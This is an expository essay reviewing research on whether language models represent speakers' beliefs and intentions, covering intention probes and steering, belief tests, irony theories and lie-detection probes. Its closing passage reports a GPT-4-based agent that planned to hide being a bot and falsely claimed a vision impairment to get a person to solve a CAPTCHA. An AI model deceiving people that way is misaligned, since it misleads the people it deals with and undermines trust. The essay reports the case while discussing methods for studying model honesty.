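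Even a model with separate frames for Anna's words and beliefs would have to compare them to draw a conclusion. The companion paper suggests that drawing the conclusion can depend on a different part of the activation. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. Intervening on one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who got the object. Intervening on another always changed who got the object, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the subspace for the reported colour also changed who got the object in 49% of cases. If conclusions about speakers work like this, researchers could change what a model reports about Anna's belief without changing whether it concludes that she was joking.

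## The speaker's intention: represented, and acted on less reliably

The third premise is that a model represents what a speaker wants from the hearer. A model could distinguish Ada's beliefs from reality perfectly and still have no information about why she is telling Ben about the weather. Researchers have studied how models represent speakers' intentions much less than how they represent beliefs.

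Suppose Ada tells a chatbot that she has built a birdhouse and that it works now. The topic is the birdhouse. Ada believes that it works, and she may want many things, such as for a bird to move in. Her communicative intention covers only what she wants the chatbot to do in response to recognizing that she wants it, such as congratulate her or point out flaws. She can state this intention ("Tell me what's wrong with it") or leave the chatbot to infer it, perhaps by mentioning that she starts selling birdhouses next week. If she hopes for praise but would hate anyone to notice that hope, she has the desire but, by Grice's definition, not the communicative intention.

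### Praise or criticism

For a single-author preprint in July 2026, Kwon wrote pairs of messages of this kind. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, which present one of 60 objects, as in "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In the clause before that ending, one sender is proud of the object and rarely shares what they make, and so wants recognition, while the other asks the reader to be blunt about the flaws.

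On new wordings, the probe scored 1.00 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with 0.48 for counting words. It also scored 1.00 in five other models from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families, where counting words scored 0.46.

The identical endings are only a partial safeguard, because the probe reads the activation just before the reply, and attention can carry anything there from the earlier clause, including the word "blunt". The held-out wordings are a better safeguard, but counting words is a weak baseline because it treats "flaws" and "weak points" as unrelated, while a language model represents them as similar. The probe might therefore work on a new wording because it detects that the message mentions criticism, not that the sender wants it. Kwon reports no baseline that captures the meanings of words but nothing about the sender, such as a classifier trained on averaged word vectors.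 Another useful test would be a message like "My last teacher only ever listed the flaws, and I'm so glad that's over", which mentions criticism without asking for it.

Only the messages asking for criticism contained a request, so the probe may also have been detecting only requests. To check, Kwon rewrote the clauses in the other messages so that the sender asked the reader just to celebrate. The probe still scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in four models. The score from counting words rose to 0.69, because people use different words to ask for praise and for criticism.

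Kwon also ruled out chat training as the source of this information, because the probe scored 0.99 in the versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B without that training. This fits Andreas's argument that a model can predict text better if it infers the writer's goals.

### When the sender doesn't say

In these messages the sender states the wish, so the probe could succeed without the model inferring anything. Kwon therefore wrote a second set in which the sender mentions only a circumstance. A sender who says the object is a birthday present for their mother is assumed to want appreciation, and one who says it is going in a portfolio is assumed to want scrutiny. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for counting words. Its lead over word counting is about half as large as for stated wishes.

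Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have detected warmth rather than intention. To test this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each of the two intentions, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. A probe that detected only warmth should score about 0.5, because the test messages are all equally neutral. The probe scored 0.83 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. Warmth can't explain all of this, but 0.63 is not far above guessing, and Kwon gives no shuffled-label score for comparison.

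The labels are also debatable. Someone who has made a birthday present for their mother may well want to hear about its flaws while there is still time to fix them. The study could have had independent readers judge what each sender wanted, but its human raters judged only the model's replies.

### From the probe to the reply

Qwen2.5-3B's default replies honoured the wish for recognition for 65% of the 60 messages and offered unrequested feedback for the rest. Kwon counted these offers with a list of typical phrases, then checked the count by having three people, including Kwon, label 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. The two labellers other than Kwon agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The phrase list agreed about equally well with the majority of the three labellers (0.74). By the majority's count, the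 default replies honoured the wish 71% of the time, so the problem isn't an artefact of the phrase list.

The replies of the two smaller Qwen models depend on the clause that reveals what the sender wants, but not reliably. The models offered feedback in 77% and 80% of their replies when the sender asked for criticism, compared with 35% and 40% when the sender wanted recognition. Kwon's description of the intention as "discarded" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

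Steering the model by adding the probe's weight vector at layer 30 raised the share of replies that honoured the wish from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At one and a half times full strength, the text became incoherent. An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted worked nearly as well (93%), but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%.

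Kwon tested whether random directions would work as well, using 24 messages. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards "wants criticism" produced feedback in 17 replies and steering it towards "wants recognition" produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions of the same size reached 14, but one reached 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16 for the real direction and 15 for the best random one. Beating all 48 random directions gives the lowest p-value possible in this test (p = 0.02), but the margin was one reply in both Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real direction tied with the best random one, though it was clearly ahead when the replies were longer.

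Kwon also checked whether the success came from picking the best layer on the same messages used for testing, by choosing the layer and strength on half of the objects and testing them on the other half. Steering still raised the share from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon did not run this check on the other four models.

### Where the steering fails

The difference-of-means vector had failed at layer 24, and strengthening it tended to produce even more unrequested feedback. Kwon suggests that the average difference between the two kinds of message is mixed up with the model's habit of offering feedback. A probe can therefore separate two intentions perfectly at a layer where the obvious steering vector has the wrong effect.

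Half of the models also left little to correct.

| Model | Wish for recognition honoured by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the bottom three models, the improvement is within the margin of error. The probe scored 1.00 in all six models, so its accuracy can't predict which ones act on the sender's wish. Kwon also tested whether this could be predicted by how closely the intention direction lines up with the words that open an appreciative reply. It could not, because Phi-3.5-mini acted on the wish most often but had the weakest alignment.

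The figures in the table come from replies that Kwon cut off after 40 tokens, or about 30 words. When Qwen2.5-3B could write 100 tokens, feedback appeared in 17 of 24 replies instead of 3, so steering towards recognition had mostly just delayed it. The effect held up better in Qwen2.5-7B. It was just as large without the first sentence of each reply, so in that model, at least, steering does more than make replies start with "Congratulations".

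Steering gave a null result on a different contrast, between senders who wanted a reader to hear about a difficulty and senders who wanted help solving it. Again, only the context showed which they wanted. The probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86, while counting words scored 0.57. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards support reduced unrequested solutions, but steering along random directions had up to three times as large an effect. Steering on unstated wishes succeeded only in a small test with 23 handwritten messages, such as one from somebody who was six months sober and wanted to tell someone. In that test, a direction learned from stated wishes raised the share of honoured wishes from 62% to 100%. Kwon calls this a smoke test and reports no comparison with random directions.

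Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that the sender had explicitly asked for. In the two smaller Qwen models, requested feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 68% to 42%.

### A wish, or the kind of reply that fits?

This side effect suggests that the direction may represent an appreciative reply rather than a sender who wants one. The probe uses the last activation before the reply, which probably contains information about what the model will write. The probe was also right about messages where the model went on to offer unwanted feedback, so it doesn't simply predict the reply, but it could be detecting how likely the model is to give feedback. If that likelihood is 35% after one kind of clause and 77% after the other, a probe could separate the two kinds perfectly without any information about what the sender wants.

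Kwon argues that steering doesn't just suppress feedback, based on a comparison of two directions. One comes from the intention labels, and the other from whether the model's replies contained feedback. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two it was between 0.09 and 0.13 in the three models where steering worked, hardly more than for random directions (0.01 to 0.09). Kwon considers this evidence decisive.

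It is weaker than that, because noise also makes directions look unrelated. Suppose both measured directions consist of the same true direction $t$, with length 1, plus separate noise with length 2.5 at right angles to everything else. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.5^2} \approx 0.14,$$

although both are estimates of the same thing. This much noise is plausible when a probe has thousands of weights and about a hundred examples. Kwon acknowledges that the feedback direction is noisy and claims only that the two are separable. Fitting the intention direction twice, on separate halves of the messages, would show how low the cosine gets from noise alone. Even directions that really are at right angles at layer 30 can affect the reply in the same way, because later layers may turn either of them into feedback.

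The loss of requested criticism also doesn't show whether the direction represents the sender's wish or only a kind of reply, since a model steered towards either "this person wants recognition" or "write something appreciative" should withhold criticism. To tell these apart, researchers could steer the model on a message that asks for bluntness and then ask it whether the sender would be pleased to get a list of flaws. The answer should change from "yes" to "no" if the direction represents the sender's wish, but stay "yes", perhaps in a friendlier tone, if it represents only a kind of reply. Kwon reports no test of this kind.

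### Water, food and firewood

Negotiations make it easier to tell beliefs, desires and intentions apart. *Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses dialogues in which two campers divide up water, food and firewood. A camper's desire is what they need most, and their belief is what they think the other camper needs most. An intention is the purpose of a particular remark, such as building rapport, describing a need or finding out what the other camper prefers.

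One test used linear probes at the end of dialogues between two campers to recover how each camper ranked three items. The probes were applied to Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Guessing gets 17% right, because there are six possible rankings. The 18 probes averaged 18%, and the best reached 28%, so they recovered almost nothing about what either camper wanted.

Jafari and colleagues got much better results with LatentQA, a method that trains a second language model to answer questions about the activations of the first. It recovered the two campers' rankings 62% and 70% of the time from a middle layer of the largest model. They conclude that the information is present but spread over more than one activation. But the second model receives the activations for every token of the dialogue and may be working out the rankings by itself. It scored 63% and 55% with activations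 from as early as layer 5, which probably still contain much of the original wording. A control task would help show how much the second model contributes, but they report none.

For the largest model, LatentQA got belief, desire and intention all correct in only 15.2% of cases, compared with 17.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 43.8% for people.

Jafari and colleagues also adjusted the model until LatentQA attributed a chosen belief, desire or intention to a camper, and then had the model write the next remark. Three other language models judged whether the adjusted or the unadjusted model's remark was closer to what the camper wrote. According to the discussion section, the adjusted models won 67% of the comparisons at 3 billion parameters and 63% at 8 billion, but the abstract swaps the two figures.

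This is weak evidence that the models normally use such information. In the tests on intention, the target came from the same remark used as the standard, so the adjustment hinted at the right answer. Some of the gain may also come from getting the model to play a camper at all. In one losing reply, the unadjusted model wrote that it was a digital assistant without physical needs. Adjusting the model towards a wrong intention would have shown how much the right one mattered.

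### Mary and the mouldy chips

Asking a model several questions about the same story can also reveal a gap between representing a mental state and acting on it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The stories are about what people know, not what they want from a hearer, but the gap resembles the one in Kwon's study.

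GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 49.5% of the questions about behaviour and 15.3% of those about reasonableness. Guessing would give 50% on each. A later version of the study added GPT-5, which scored 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0% on the same three types of question. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these figures may not describe current systems.

A score of 15.3% on a question with two answers means the model consistently uses the wrong information, probably the facts of the story rather than what the character knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, as if the neighbour knew about the snake.

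In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to consider someone's mental state from reasoning about it correctly. Models' errors seem to come partly from the first step, because reminding them of the mental state improves their answers. When Gu and colleagues put GPT-4o's own answer about a character's awareness into the prompt, its score on predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. Its score on judging whether behaviour was reasonable rose only to 42.2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 24.9% to 84.1%.

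However, the awareness scores may overstate how well the models recognize what the character knows. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model probably answers "no" by habit, in which case it lacks the knowledge rather than failing to apply it. Gu and colleagues left out stories where the character knows the facts because a model could answer those from the facts alone, but such stories would still show which models always answer "no".

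*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an even wider gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on the test procedure. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, brief extra training on a related question and its answer raised it only to 37.1%, and the two together raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model that question and answer in the prompt, without training, raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

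Saxena and colleagues point out that such gains don't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, because the help may have supplied some of it. Models can also fail when they are given the correct mental states. The researchers gave three models a table of these states for stories in which people's mental states change over time, and the best model still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly.

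The gap also appears when the model itself has to act on beliefs. In the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), which require several agents to coordinate, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. These tasks also require planning, so a model may fail them even if it applies the beliefs correctly. Running the same tasks with every agent's beliefs written into the prompt would show how many failures come from planning.

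## Irony: does the model compare words with belief?

Irony tests the fourth and fifth premises together. To recognize the irony when Ada says "Lovely weather" under a shared umbrella, a model would have to compare her words with what she believes and use the result to interpret her remark. This assumes that irony is a gap between words and belief, which linguists and psychologists have disputed for over forty years.

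### Opposite, echo or pretence

On Grice's account, Ada openly says something she doesn't believe, so Ben looks for a related meaning, usually the opposite. He needs to represent what she said, what she believes, and that she expects him to notice the difference. The account doesn't explain why she would say the opposite of what she means rather than say it directly. According to Popa-Wyatt (2014), Gricean accounts also leave out the attitudes that irony expresses, such as mockery, scorn and teasing.

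*Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (Sperber and Wilson, 1981) offers an alternative. Its example, "What lovely weather", is almost the same as Ada's remark, and on the traditional view it means "What awful weather". The paper instead explains irony through the difference between using words and mentioning them. Somebody who says that "rain" has four letters mentions the word and makes no claim about the weather. Similarly, an ironic speaker mentions a thought without claiming that it is true. If Ben had promised in the morning that the weather would be lovely, Ada is echoing him in the downpour to show how silly his promise looks now.

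The thought doesn't have to come from anyone in particular. *On Irony and Negation* (Giora, 1995) describes the speaker in this theory as echoing a specific or an imaginary opinion and treating it with "ridicule or scorn". Ada could be echoing what people generally hope for on a day out. Ben has to represent the thought, who might hold it, and what Ada thinks of it. So he still has to attribute a belief, but it may be one he held himself that morning.

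Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, propose that an ironic speaker pretends to be "an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience". Ada plays somebody foolish enough to call this weather lovely, talking to somebody who would take it seriously, and she wants Ben to recognise the pretence. Ben has to distinguish Ada from the character she plays, and himself from that character's audience. Wilson later argued that standard cases of irony require an echo but not pretence.

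Unlike the traditional theory, the echoic theory requires something for the speaker to echo, and researchers can test this difference. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, built a reading test on it and judged the traditional theory inadequate.

### Where "believes the opposite" fails

An ironic remark can be literally true. Suppose Ben walks across Ada's clean floor in muddy boots, and she says, "I do love guests who wipe their feet." She really does love such guests, so comparing her words with her belief reveals no mismatch. Reversing her words gives the wrong meaning, because she doesn't hate such guests. The echoic theory explains the remark better, as mockery of the thought that Ben is such a guest, or that guests can be expected to behave. On the pretence theory, she is pretending to be a host who hasn't noticed the mud.

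Understatement is also hard to explain as reversal. In an example from Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, somebody in a blizzard says, "It's a little chilly out." The speaker believes it is at least a little chilly, and means that it is extremely cold. Reversing the sentence would instead give "It isn't chilly at all."

Questions are neither true nor false, so an ironic question makes no claim to reverse. If Ada asks Ben in the downpour whether he has brought the sun cream, her question has no opposite that she could believe. The same is true of requests. *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (Ghosh, Musi and colleagues, 2019) discusses a parent who asks a noisy person, "could you be just a little louder, please? My baby isn't trying to sleep". The second sentence can be reversed, but the request works mainly because its exaggerated politeness reminds the hearer how a considerate person is expected to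 behave.

Such cases seem to be a minority, at least on Twitter. Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,000 ironic tweets and paid five people to rewrite each one as the message its author meant. A linguist sorted 500 of the rewritten messages by method, sometimes assigning more than one. Of these, 42.2% replaced a word with its opposite, such as "hate" for "love", and 28.4% used a simple negation. Only 3.2% required a further inference, such as turning "I'm gonna buy a yacht" into "I am so poor" when the author had made 174 that month.

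These figures probably overstate how often irony means the opposite. The instructions defined irony as using words to express "something other than and especially the opposite of the literal meaning", which encourages people to look for opposites. A negation also isn't always an opposite, because a speech that is "not encouraging" may be merely dull. It is still reasonable to look for a gap between words and belief in the most common kind of irony, but a model could pass every test of this kind without understanding what Ada meant about the mud.

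The tweets also help assess one rival explanation, that a model reacts to positive words next to a bad situation. In 38.7% of them, both parts of the clash were in the message itself, including its hashtags and images. The other 61.3% left one part out, as in "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)". A model that relied on the clash would often have to supply the bad situation from its knowledge of the world. A large language model could easily do that, and it wouldn't need to represent what the writer believes.

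### Models with irony built in

The basic Rational Speech Act model can't interpret irony, so Kao and Goodman (2015) extended it to handle ironic remarks about the weather. They collected data using nine pictures of weather, from good to bad, and five remarks, from "The weather is terrible" to "The weather is amazing". A group of 49 people judged how likely each state of the weather was and how a speaker would feel about it. Another 120 judged what a speaker meant by each remark, what the speaker felt, and whether the remark was ironic.

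The listener in Kao and Goodman's model infers the weather and the speaker's feelings together. This can make irony possible because people who call the weather "amazing" and people who call it "terrible" both have strong feelings about it. In a blizzard, the listener can infer from "amazing" that the speaker feels strongly, and from the snow that the feeling is bad.

The listener described by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues weighs up rhetorical strategies instead of feelings. In their model, (RSA)², the rule $f_r$ for each strategy $r$ replaces literal truth in the first step:

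$$P_{\text{lit}}(m \mid c,u,r) \propto f_r(c,m,u)\,P(m \mid c).$$

Here $m$ is the meaning, $c$ the context and $u$ the remark.

If the rules are strict, most of the work is already done by the time the listener averages over the strategies. Suppose somebody calls the weather "amazing" in a blizzard, and the literal rule allows only "amazing" while the irony rule allows only "terrible". Then

$$P_L(\text{terrible} \mid c,u) = P(\text{irony} \mid c,u).$$

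If irony has a probability of 0.8, so does the meaning "terrible". The interpretation therefore depends on how the listener knows that irony is likely, which the formula does not specify.

For the weather remarks, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took these probabilities from people's judgments of whether each remark was ironic. They also trained a small neural network on people's interpretations to learn the rules. Their model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.128 for their reimplementation of Kao and Goodman's model. This advantage is very small, given that their model receives people's judgments of irony as an input.

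They also combined (RSA)² with a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked it multiple-choice questions about short scenarios and converted its scores for the option numbers into probabilities, averaging over up to ten orderings of the options. The questions were about either which strategy the speaker was using or what the speaker meant given a particular strategy. The test had 25 ironic scenarios and 25 literal ones.

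When asked directly what the speaker meant, Mistral gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48 in the ironic scenarios and 0.95 in the literal ones. All the (RSA)² versions exceeded 0.8 in the ironic scenarios. The best version, which used only the strategy Mistral rated more likely, fell to 0.77 in the literal scenarios but raised the average over all 50 scenarios from 0.73 to 0.85.

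The loss on literal remarks came from Mistral's judgments of irony. The model gave irony a probability of 0.88 when the speaker was ironic, but also 0.45 when the speaker was sincere. Reasoning about what else the speaker could have said contributed little. When the researchers made all meanings equally likely before the remark, the probability of the correct meaning fell to between 0.44 and 0.51. They concluded that most of the pragmatic listener's gain came from the original prior probabilities.

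These results show that a variable for sincerity helps when researchers build one in. Because the researchers' formula, rather than Mistral, connected the answer about irony to the answer about meaning, the results don't show that Mistral has such a variable or uses it to interpret remarks. They do suggest that Mistral had some information about irony that it didn't use when asked directly what the speaker meant. SimpleToM found a similar gap between awareness and behaviour.

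### Steering a model to write ironically

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it contains anything like a sincerity variable. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in those activations that make a model produce irony, sarcasm, metaphors or idioms. They used four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct) and six languages (English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German).

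The researchers computed each direction as a difference of means. For irony, they subtracted the model's average activation on literal image captions from its average on ironic texts. They then gave the model a new caption, told it to continue the sentence, and added the direction at one layer while it processed the prompt. Another language model judged whether the continuation was ironic. Its judgments matched a human's on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese texts across all four figures of speech.

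The table gives the results for directions learned in one language and applied in another, averaged over models and languages.

| Figure of speech | Share of texts without steering | Share with steering | Comparisons with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 of 120 |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 of 120 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 of 48 |

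On average, steering roughly tripled the share of ironic texts, but more than 90% were still not ironic. The effect varied widely across models and languages. With directions learned and applied in the same language, the share of ironic texts rose by 29.4 percentage points for Qwen3-32B in German and by 1.4 points for Llama in English. Steering toward sarcasm hardly changed the share of sarcastic texts. In a smaller test with Qwen3-8B in English, increasing the steering strength by 50% produced no sarcasm and left 72% of the continuations mostly incoherent. The difference between irony and sarcasm may not mean much, though, since Zeng and Li report that most computational linguists use the two terms interchangeably.

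The direction might represent that the speaker doesn't believe the words, but it might also represent negative sentiment or writing style. Because directions carry over between languages, they can't represent only particular ironic words, but a complaining tone or an informal style could carry over too.

Style is a serious possibility, because the English ironic examples were tweets, which differ from image captions in many ways besides irony. To check this, Liu and colleagues used literal examples from the same sources as the ironic ones and tested the new directions on other prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the average gain in irony rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points, so the difference between tweets and captions can't explain the whole effect in that model. For Llama, the gain was close to zero with either set of literal examples.

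Another of their controls suggests that much of the effect isn't specific to any figure of speech. For English and Chinese texts, directions for the intended figure raised its frequency by 9.2 points on average, while directions averaged from the other figures raised it by 6.7 points. These numbers combine all four figures, so the gap could be different for irony alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions can reflect genre, register, wording and meaning as well as the intended figure.

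Negative sentiment remains a plausible explanation, because ironic tweets usually complain about something. Researchers could check this by counting the sincere complaints the steered model writes, and by testing the direction on ironic complaints about good things, such as "Dreadful weather" said on a sunny beach. If the direction tracks disbelief, it should separate these from sincere complaints. A probe trained to detect sarcasm would need the same tests, because it could also score well by detecting complaints or informal writing.

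Even a direction that passed these tests would show only how to make a model write ironically, not how the model understands irony. In one example, the steered Ministral was given a caption about a woman on the phone, and continued it with an annoyed "Great" and the word "urgent" in quotation marks. A model can learn from its training text that ironic people write this way, without comparing anyone's words with their beliefs. To study understanding, researchers would have to change the activations while the model reads someone else's remark, then ask the model about it.

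### A proposed experiment

*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on scenes that keep a remark the same but change what the speaker knows. In one, somebody asks, "Can you open the window?" If the speaker doesn't know that the handle is broken, this is a request. If both characters know, and each knows that the other knows, it is probably a real question about whether the window still opens. Other scenes ended in sarcasm, hyperbole or a rhetorical question. The study examined only the model's answers, not its activations, and found that the model often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed.

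The experiment below is a proposal, not a published study. It would apply the same idea to irony and add a belief probe and steering. In the main scene, Ada and Ben work in an office with the blinds down. The morning is sunny until ten, when it starts to pour. They look outside together at half past ten and not again. At eleven, while it is still pouring, Ada says, "Lovely weather." She is being ironic and can expect Ben to realize it because he saw the rain with her.

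If they had looked outside at half past nine instead, the same remark would be an honest mistake, though the texts would differ by only one word. Another pair of scenes would start with rain and end with sun. If Ada and Ben looked out at half past nine in that pair, Ada would think it was still raining, so her remark would be ironic even though the sun was shining. The weather should change at different times in different stories, so that no time of day always goes with irony.

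The model would then have to classify Ada's remark as sincere or ironic. Asking whether she meant the weather was good or bad wouldn't work, because in these scenes her meaning always matches her belief, so a model could answer from her belief alone.

Researchers should train the belief probe on stories without irony, in which Ada sees or misses a change in the weather and says nothing about it. Her belief must differ from the real weather in some of these stories so that the probe can distinguish the two. Researchers would then apply the probe to the new scenes at the point just before Ada speaks. In the scene where she has seen the rain, they would steer the model towards "Ada believes it is sunny" and ask again about her remark.

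The predictions below assume that each model uses only one method. A model that uses a sentiment clash compares the remark with the real weather, while one that uses word cues responds to "lovely", "sunny" and "pour" wherever they occur.

| Scene | Belief comparison | Sentiment clash | Word cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now raining, Ada saw the rain | Ironic | Ironic | Same answer in the first four rows |
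| Now raining, Ada saw only the sun | Sincere | Ironic | Same |
| Now sunny, Ada saw the sun | Sincere | Sincere | Same |
| Now sunny, Ada saw only the rain | Ironic | Sincere | Same |
| Now raining, Ada saw the rain, belief steered to "sunny" | Changes to sincere | Stays ironic | No change |
| The same steering, but Ada says "Dreadful weather" | Changes from sincere to ironic | Stays sincere | No change |
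| The same steering, but Ada is a farmer who needs rain and says "Lovely weather" | Changes from sincere to ironic | Stays ironic | No change |

"Dreadful weather" tests whether the model combines Ada's belief with her words. A direction that only made the model answer "sincere" more often would do so for both remarks. If the model compares words with belief, the same steering should make it call "Lovely weather" sincere and "Dreadful weather" ironic.

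The test includes the farmer because a direction for sunny weather may also represent cheerfulness. More cheerfulness would make "Lovely weather" seem more sincere, whoever says it. But a farmer who needs rain would be disappointed by sun, so if the direction represents her belief about the weather, steering toward sunny weather should make her remark seem ironic.

Two further questions would show whether the steering changed only the model's representation of Ada's belief. The model should still answer that it is raining, but it should now answer that Ada thinks it is sunny. If it doesn't give the second answer, the steering has failed to change that representation, and an unchanged answer about irony is no evidence against belief comparison. If it does give the second answer but still calls her remark ironic, it probably isn't using the belief to interpret her. Researchers should also steer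 with random directions of the same size as a control.

The scenes should also vary in whether Ada has something to echo. Half the scenes in each row of the table could mention a forecast of a lovely day. On Sperber and Wilson's theory, the forecast should make the ironic remarks easier to recognise. If the model calls Ada ironic whenever there is a forecast, even when she has seen only the sun, it has learned to associate forecasts with irony.

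Even a clear success would cover only irony in which the words contradict the speaker's belief. In the muddy-boots scene, Ada believes what she says, so a test would have to steer something else, such as whether she has noticed the mud.

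## Lies: told by characters and told by the model

Ada's lie on the phone contradicts what she believes, just as her joke under the umbrella does, but with the lie she hides this from Ben. A model is only a hearer when it reads about Ada, but it becomes a speaker when it answers a customer's question, and some of its statements may conflict with what it represents as true.

The term "deception detection" covers three tasks. In the first two, a model detects that a character in a story is lying, or that a user is lying to it. In the third, a researcher uses a model's activations to detect when the model's statement conflicts with what it represents as true. Each task requires telling lies apart from honest mistakes and from true statements that mislead.

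| Speaker | False statement that isn't a lie | Lie | Misleading truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character: Noor serves a drink made with almond milk | "This is oat milk." She missed the swap. | "This is oat milk." She saw the swap. | "I filled the pitcher with oat milk." She did, but then she saw a coworker swap it. |
| A user: a tenant wants a chatbot's help with a complaint | "The heating is broken." She doesn't know that it now works. | "The heating is broken." She is sitting next to a warm radiator. | "The radiators have been cold all week." She turned them off. |
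| The model: a shop's chatbot answers a question about a kettle | "There is no recall." Its list of recalls is out of date. | "There is no recall." It has read the recall notice and wants the customer to buy the kettle. | "It passed its safety tests last year." It did, but the chatbot has read the recall notice. |

We know from the story which milk is in Noor's pitcher and what she saw. The chatbot talking to the tenant usually can't check the radiators, so it has to rely on what she writes. When the chatbot itself makes a statement, researchers can't read its belief in the text, so they have to measure that belief before they can call the statement a lie.

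It is also debatable whether a model intends anything, and some studies leave intention out of the definition. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as generating statements the model believes to be false. By that definition, the chatbot's remark about safety tests isn't a lie, so a perfect detector of such lies would not flag it.

### Lies told by characters and users

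White lies are a useful test of whether a model notices a character's lie. Suppose Ben's aunt knits him an ugly sweater and he tells her he loves it. Ben isn't in trouble and has little to gain, so a model can't recognise the lie from a motive like fear of punishment. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested models on white lies told in conversations, and the leading models of the time did substantially worse than people.

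To understand Ben's lie, a model has to represent that he dislikes the sweater, that he says the opposite, and that he wants to spare his aunt's feelings. A low score doesn't show which of these the model missed. It may have represented all three but failed to use them, as GPT-4o did with Mary and the mouldy chips.

Activations could help locate the failure, but the studies of what Noor and Anna believe don't cover lying. Their results suggest that a model represents a character's belief and could compare it with her words, but not that it makes this comparison.

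The evidence on users has a similar gap. Kwon probed for what the sender of a message wants, but none of the messages gave reason to doubt the sender's honesty. A test could use a conversation in which a tenant first mentions that her flat is too hot and later writes that the heating is broken. A probe might detect only that the two statements seem inconsistent, so the test would also need a version in which the heating fails between the two messages and the tenant is telling the truth.

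### Probes for true and false sentences

Work on the model's own lies developed from probes that distinguish true sentences from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, trained a classifier on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

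The classifier averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama. For OPT, it correctly classified 81% of the sentences about cities and 62% of those about elements. The same kind of classifier averaged 54% when trained on representations from BERT, an older language model. OPT also scored 54% when given a few labeled examples and asked to judge the sentences itself, so OPT's activations contained more information about truth than its answers showed.

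OPT and Llama were mostly reading sentences that somebody else had written, so the experiment did not test lying, despite the paper's title. Even a false sentence that a model writes itself need not be a lie. Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the words "Pluto is the smallest", and it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Pluto is in fact the second largest, but "the smallest" leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. If the model's activations then mark the finished sentence as false, the model has written something that conflicts with what it represents as true, but this may only be because of how the sentence began.

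The case for calling a model's statement a lie is stronger when the model also writes down a plan to mislead. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent based on GPT-4 that tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then claimed to be a human with impaired vision.

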